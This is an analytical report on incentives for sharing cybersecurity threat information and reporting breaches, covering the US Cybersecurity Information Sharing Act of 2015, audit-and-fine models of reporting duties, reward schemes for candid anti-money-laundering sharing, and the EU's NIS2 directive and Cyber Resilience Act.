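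According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026), companies that share threat information under the Act are immune from antitrust claims and other suits over the sharing, and public-records laws do not require government bodies to release what they receive. WilmerHale's *Critical National Security Law, CISA 2015, Set to Expire* (2025) adds that companies keep any legal privilege attached to the information, and that regulators face limits on using it against them. In return, companies must remove personal details before sharing.

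In the ten-member example, sending a report leaves the sender worse off by 3. If legal risk accounts for 1 of that loss, the Act reduces the loss to 2, and a member who chooses only once still does better by withholding the report. Protection changes the decision only for members who were already close to sharing, such as one whose net loss was 0.5 and who now gains 0.5. For everyone else, other incentives can be weaker and still work. A refundable fee has to exceed only 2 instead of 3. If members deal with each other repeatedly and notice a withheld report one time in ten, sharing is worthwhile for anyone with a discount factor of at least 0.74, compared with 0.83 before.

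The professionals whom Reittinger and colleagues interviewed most often feared that recipients would reveal the sender's breach. The Act does little to address this fear. The government may keep a report secret, but members of a sharing group can still disclose the breach.

### Why a duty needs audits

By 2015, laws in 47 American states could require companies to notify people whose personal data had leaked. Notification lets those people protect themselves, and the embarrassment it causes gives companies a reason to prevent breaches. European law developed more around reports to an authority, which can warn other companies without naming the victim. *The Economics of Mandatory Security Breach Reporting to Authorities* (Laube and Böhme, 2015) models this kind of duty.

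In their model, a company that detects a breach can report it, which costs c in paperwork and bad publicity, or stay silent. The authority audits a random share a of the silent companies. If an audit uncovers a breach, the company bears the cost c after all and also pays a fine S. Reporting is at least as good as silence if

a · (c + S) ≥ c, or a ≥ c / (c + S)

Without audits, no fine is large enough to make a company report. With audits, the larger the fine, the fewer audits are needed. Laube and Böhme illustrate the burden of auditing with Germany, which had about 80,000 companies with more than 50 employees in 2012.

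| Fine compared with the cost of reporting | Share to audit | Audits if the duty covers 80,000 companies |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 40,000 |
| 4 times | 20% | 16,000 |
| 9 times | 10% | 8,000 |
| 19 times | 5% | 4,000 |

The share a can also stand for the chance that an unreported breach comes to light in some other way, such as when the attackers reveal it. In November 2023 the extortion gang ALPHV announced that it had complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that the software company MeridianLink had not disclosed the gang's attack. The commission had recently adopted a rule giving listed companies four business days to disclose a breach once they judge it important to investors, but the rule had not yet taken effect.

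### Breaches that nobody noticed

An audit that finds an unreported breach does not show whether the company hid the breach or never noticed it. Laube and Böhme assume that companies miss 20% of their breaches and that the authority imposes the same fine in either case. At the lowest audit rate a that makes companies report, a company that missed its breach expects to lose a · (c + S), where c is the cost of reporting and S is the fine. This equals c, so on average the company loses as much as one that reported.

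Laube and Böhme warn that raising the fine to save on audits harms these innocent companies. Their average loss stays at c, because audits become rarer as the fine grows, but a few of them pay very large fines and the rest pay nothing.

Excusing companies that didn't know about a breach would be fairer, but it would give them a reason not to look for one. Fining them distorts their security spending. The model in Laube and Böhme's *Mandatory Security Information Sharing with Authorities* (2015) predicts that companies under a reporting duty spend too much on detecting breaches and too little on preventing them.

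Whether the duty is worth having depends heavily on how easily breaches spread between companies. The table shows the first model's solution for two companies. A breach costs its victim 1, the fine is also 1, and reporting costs 0.2, so the authority audits 17% of companies that report no breach. Its warnings make a breach 16% less likely to spread.

| | Spreads 30% of the time, no duty | Spreads 30% of the time, duty | Spreads 80% of the time, no duty | Spreads 80% of the time, duty |
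|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security spending per company | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Chance of a breach | 45% | 35% | 100% | 53% |
| Expected total cost per company | 0.77 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

When breaches seldom spread between partner companies, a reporting duty prevents some of them but costs more than it saves. When breaches spread easily, companies without the duty don't protect themselves at all, since a breach would probably reach them through their partner anyway. With the duty, the prospect of reporting costs and fines makes some protection worthwhile.

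Even if the authority's warnings worked perfectly for every reported breach, the cost in the first case would fall only to 0.776, still above the 0.773 with no duty. These figures count fines as a loss, although the state collects them. If fines are excluded, a duty with perfect warnings costs slightly less than no duty, but the duty in the table still costs more. The model leaves out the cost of the audits.

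Laube and Böhme conclude that a reporting duty makes sense when reporting costs little, breaches spread easily, companies detect most breaches and the authority gives useful advice. They found no evidence on how useful such advice is. They also assume that nobody reports incidents that didn't happen, though they note that other reporting laws have led to over-reporting. A company that risks a fine only for failing to report has a strong incentive to report anything doubtful, and the authority then has to sort through the reports, as a bounty program does when it receives many junk submissions.

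### Rewarding reports that prove right

A reporting duty can make a company send a report, but getting the company to share its best judgment is harder. *Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate* (Ni, Zheng and Birge, 2026) studies this problem for banks that each see part of a money-laundering operation, and suggests that the same reasoning applies to threat reports.

Each bank trains a program to recognise suspicious transfers and sends the program's settings, but not the customers' data, to a coordinator. The coordinator averages the settings and returns a combined program. All the banks benefit from better detection, but each must do the work of investigating its own accounts. Customers also dislike delays and frozen accounts, so a vigilant bank loses some of them to laxer rivals. Each bank therefore has an incentive to understate its suspicions.

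Ni and colleagues' remedy gives banks credit once somebody verifies whether a transfer was illicit. For each earlier period in which the bank stated a probability r, it earns

γ^k · C · (1 − (y − r)²)

where k is the number of periods before the verdict, C is the loss that stopping the transfer prevents, and y is 1 if the transfer was illicit and 0 if not. The last factor is the quadratic scoring rule used to reward truthful forecasts. γ is a number below 1, which they estimate should be about 0.87. If C is 100, a bank that reports 0.8 for three periods before the transfer turns out to be illicit earns 219. One that reports 0 until the last period and then 0.8 earns 84. The credit need not be money. A regulator could reduce the bank's penalties, or the coordinator could give it earlier access to the combined program.

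The paper describes awarding this credit when a transfer is confirmed illicit, but its proof that honest reporting is best requires the coordinator to score transfers that prove legitimate too. Otherwise a bank that believes a transfer is 70% likely to be illicit does best by claiming certainty, since a wrong accusation loses it no credit. The proof also requires that the bank's report not affect the chance of learning the truth. That may hold for laundering, which audits and police inquiries can uncover independently, but an intrusion at a company often becomes known only because that company reports it.

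Ni and colleagues simulated seven markets, each treated as a single institution, and compared five arrangements. Welfare here means the benefit of detection minus the burdens of investigation, leaked information and lost customers.

| Arrangement | Share of best attainable welfare | Illicit transfers missed |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | 54% | 22% |
| Voluntary sharing without rewards, which 5 of 7 join | 62% | 21% |
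| Compulsory sharing without rewards | 56% | 21% |
| Sharing with the reward scheme, which all 7 join | 87% | 10% |
| Ideal planner who sees everything | 100% | 7% |

Requiring institutions to share without rewarding them achieves little more than having them work alone, and less than letting them choose whether to share. The reward scheme does better but also raises more false alarms. In a related test, truthful sharing wrongly flagged 5.7% of legitimate transfers, twice the rate when institutions worked alone. About 0.4% of the transfers were illicit, so among a million transfers, sharing would catch roughly 480 more illicit ones than working alone and wrongly flag about 29,000 more legitimate ones.

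These figures are based on synthetic transfers that IBM produced for testing detection programs, and the researchers fitted the model's costs to the same data. The percentages show how the model behaves and are not estimates for real banks, still less for a security community. Incentives explain only part of the gain in detection. Depending on the market, the researchers attribute between 19% and 29% of it to more honest reporting, and much of the rest to pooling data.

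The "backfiring mandate" of the title is a theoretical result that the simulations don't show, since every form of sharing beat isolation in them. In the theory, when competition is intense, banks that share without rewards dilute their reports so much that the combined program is worse than the honest programs they would have built alone. They also bear the burdens of sharing, so they end up worse off than in isolation. Ni and colleagues assume rather than derive the two main steps, that competition makes reports nearly worthless and that diluted reports make detection worse than in isolation, though they support both with a simpler model.

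The paper applies the result to voluntary sharing, which is hard to accept because, in its own model, a bank that stays out gets what it would get in isolation, so no bank would join a group that left it worse off. The argument works better for banks that the law requires to join but cannot force to be candid. For compulsory sharing that is fully candid, the paper proves a weaker result, that such sharing does worse than the reward scheme when competition is very strong.

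Gal-Or and Ghose found, by contrast, that tougher competition makes firms share more, because sharing reassures customers and reduces price competition. The two models differ mainly in what customers notice. A security vendor can advertise its access to other vendors' data, while a bank's customers notice when it freezes their accounts. Companies that would have to lock customers out to act on a warning are more like the banks.

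### The American Act since its first lapse

Congress set the 2015 Act to expire after ten years, and it lapsed at the end of September 2025. Congress revived it on 12 November, but only until 30 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Expires*, 2025). It lapsed again for a few days until a funding bill of 3 February extended it to the end of September (Inside Privacy, *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026*, 2026). A further stopgap keeps it in force until 11 December 2026.

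The Trump administration and members of both parties support a long renewal. According to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), the obstacle is Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee and wants the renewal to restrict government contacts with social media companies about what people post. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reports that the House version of the annual defence bill would extend the Act for ten years and the Senate version would not. On 1 November, thirty-five business groups asked for the longer extension, arguing that AI systems now find and exploit flaws so quickly that defenders have to share faster.

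The lapses provide little evidence of how much the protections matter. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, told Roll Call that sharing had not seen "too much change" without a long-term law, but he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged newcomers from starting to share and others from sharing more. That is plausible, because established members have contracts and habits, while a newcomer's lawyers look first at the law. But it is one person's impression, and his organisation consists of companies that joined in order to share. Counting new members in several ISACs before, during and after the lapses would be a better test.

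Daniel also wants Congress to update the Act's definitions to account for AI, for example by covering distillation attacks, in which someone copies an AI model by training another on its answers. The Congressional Research Service notes that the definitions don't explicitly cover industrial control systems or devices such as home routers, which attackers have targeted.

### What the government's exchange delivered

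The Act also required the Department of Homeland Security to set up a way to receive threat information from companies. The department's cybersecurity agency, CISA, runs the resulting program, Automated Indicator Sharing, which lets participants' computers exchange indicators, such as malicious addresses, with government computers. Participation is free, and members can receive data without sending any. The department's inspector general gives figures for the program in *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025).

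| Year | Participants | Indicators shared (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 |
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 |
| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 |

The number of participants fell by 65% between 2020 and 2024 even though the Act's protections were in force throughout, so legal protection was evidently not enough to keep them. The inspector general blames inadequate outreach by the agency. Data quality may also have mattered, since an earlier review, DHS OIG (2022), found limited progress in improving it.

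The volume of indicators is a poor measure of how many members contribute. It collapsed in 2022 after a single federal participant, which had supplied about nine million indicators, stopped contributing. It recovered in 2024 because one security company joined in March and supplied 89% of the indicators in the collection open to all participants. A few contributors also dominated the COVID-19 coalition and ThreatFox, but neither depended as heavily on a single organisation.

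The exchange costs about $1 million a month to run. At that rate, each indicator cost roughly $11 in 2023 and just over $1 in 2024, which shows how easily one bulk supplier can make the program look efficient. A more important measure is how many indicators helped a participant stop an attack that its own defences would have missed, but the inspector general's figures don't include that. The ten participants who answered the review's questions called the exchange useful, but the reviewers had approached 135, and those who replied were probably more satisfied than the rest.

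### Reporting duties in America and Europe

In 2022 Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, which will require organisations in fields such as energy, health and finance to report a serious incident to CISA within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24 hours. These duties begin only when CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024 and later postponed the final version to May 2026.

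The law combines legal protection for companies that report with enforcement against those that don't. Nobody can sue a company merely because it filed a report, and public-records laws don't apply to the reports. A company that fails to report faces a request for information, then a subpoena, and finally a court order. The agency takes these steps only when it suspects an incident, so enforcement depends on it learning of breaches in other ways.

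The Congressional Research Service describes the two American laws as complementary. The 2015 Act supports a continuous exchange in all directions that may prevent attacks, while the 2022 law provides occasional reports about attacks that have already happened. The Service adds that Congress could require some companies, such as security firms and cloud providers, to take part in the exchange. Ni and colleagues' argument about diluted reports would apply most strongly to that option.

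The European Union relies more on audits and fines. Its NIS2 directive of 2022 requires medium-sized and large organisations in important industries to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, a fuller report within 72 hours and a final one within a month. Authorities can routinely audit "essential" organisations, such as large power companies, but can act against "important" ones only when they have signs of a violation. The maximum fine for an essential organisation is €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Member states had until October 2024 to write the directive into national law, but 19 of the 27 had not fully done so by May 2025.

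Keeping reports confidential makes a reporting duty much cheaper to enforce, because such fines then work even if authorities catch few silent companies. Laube and Böhme cite an estimate that a company loses 2.1% of its market value on average within two days of announcing a breach. For a company with a market value and a turnover of €1 billion each, that loss is €21 million, and the maximum fine is €20 million. If every report became public, the authority would have to catch 51% of silent companies for the fine to work. If reports stay confidential and only one in 20 leaks, the expected loss from reporting is about €1 million, and catching 5% is enough.

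The 24-hour reporting deadline runs from when an organisation becomes aware of an incident. An organisation that did not know about an incident is therefore excused from reporting it, and if a company stays silent, the authority must prove that it knew. The directive narrows this loophole by separately requiring organisations to be able to handle incidents, so failing to look for them is also an offence.

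The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU regulation of 2024, extends reporting duties to makers of software and connected devices. It requires them, from 11 September 2026, to report flaws that attackers are already exploiting, with the same 24-hour and 72-hour deadlines and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. This duty should produce far fewer junk reports than an open bounty, because a maker must have evidence of an attack.

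Most of the regulation's other duties are due to apply from December 2027, and one of them addresses free riding on open-source projects. A manufacturer that finds a flaw in a component it uses will have to tell whoever maintains the component and share the code of any fix it has written. For example, a company that repairs a flaw in its own copy of curl would have to share the repair with curl's maintainers.
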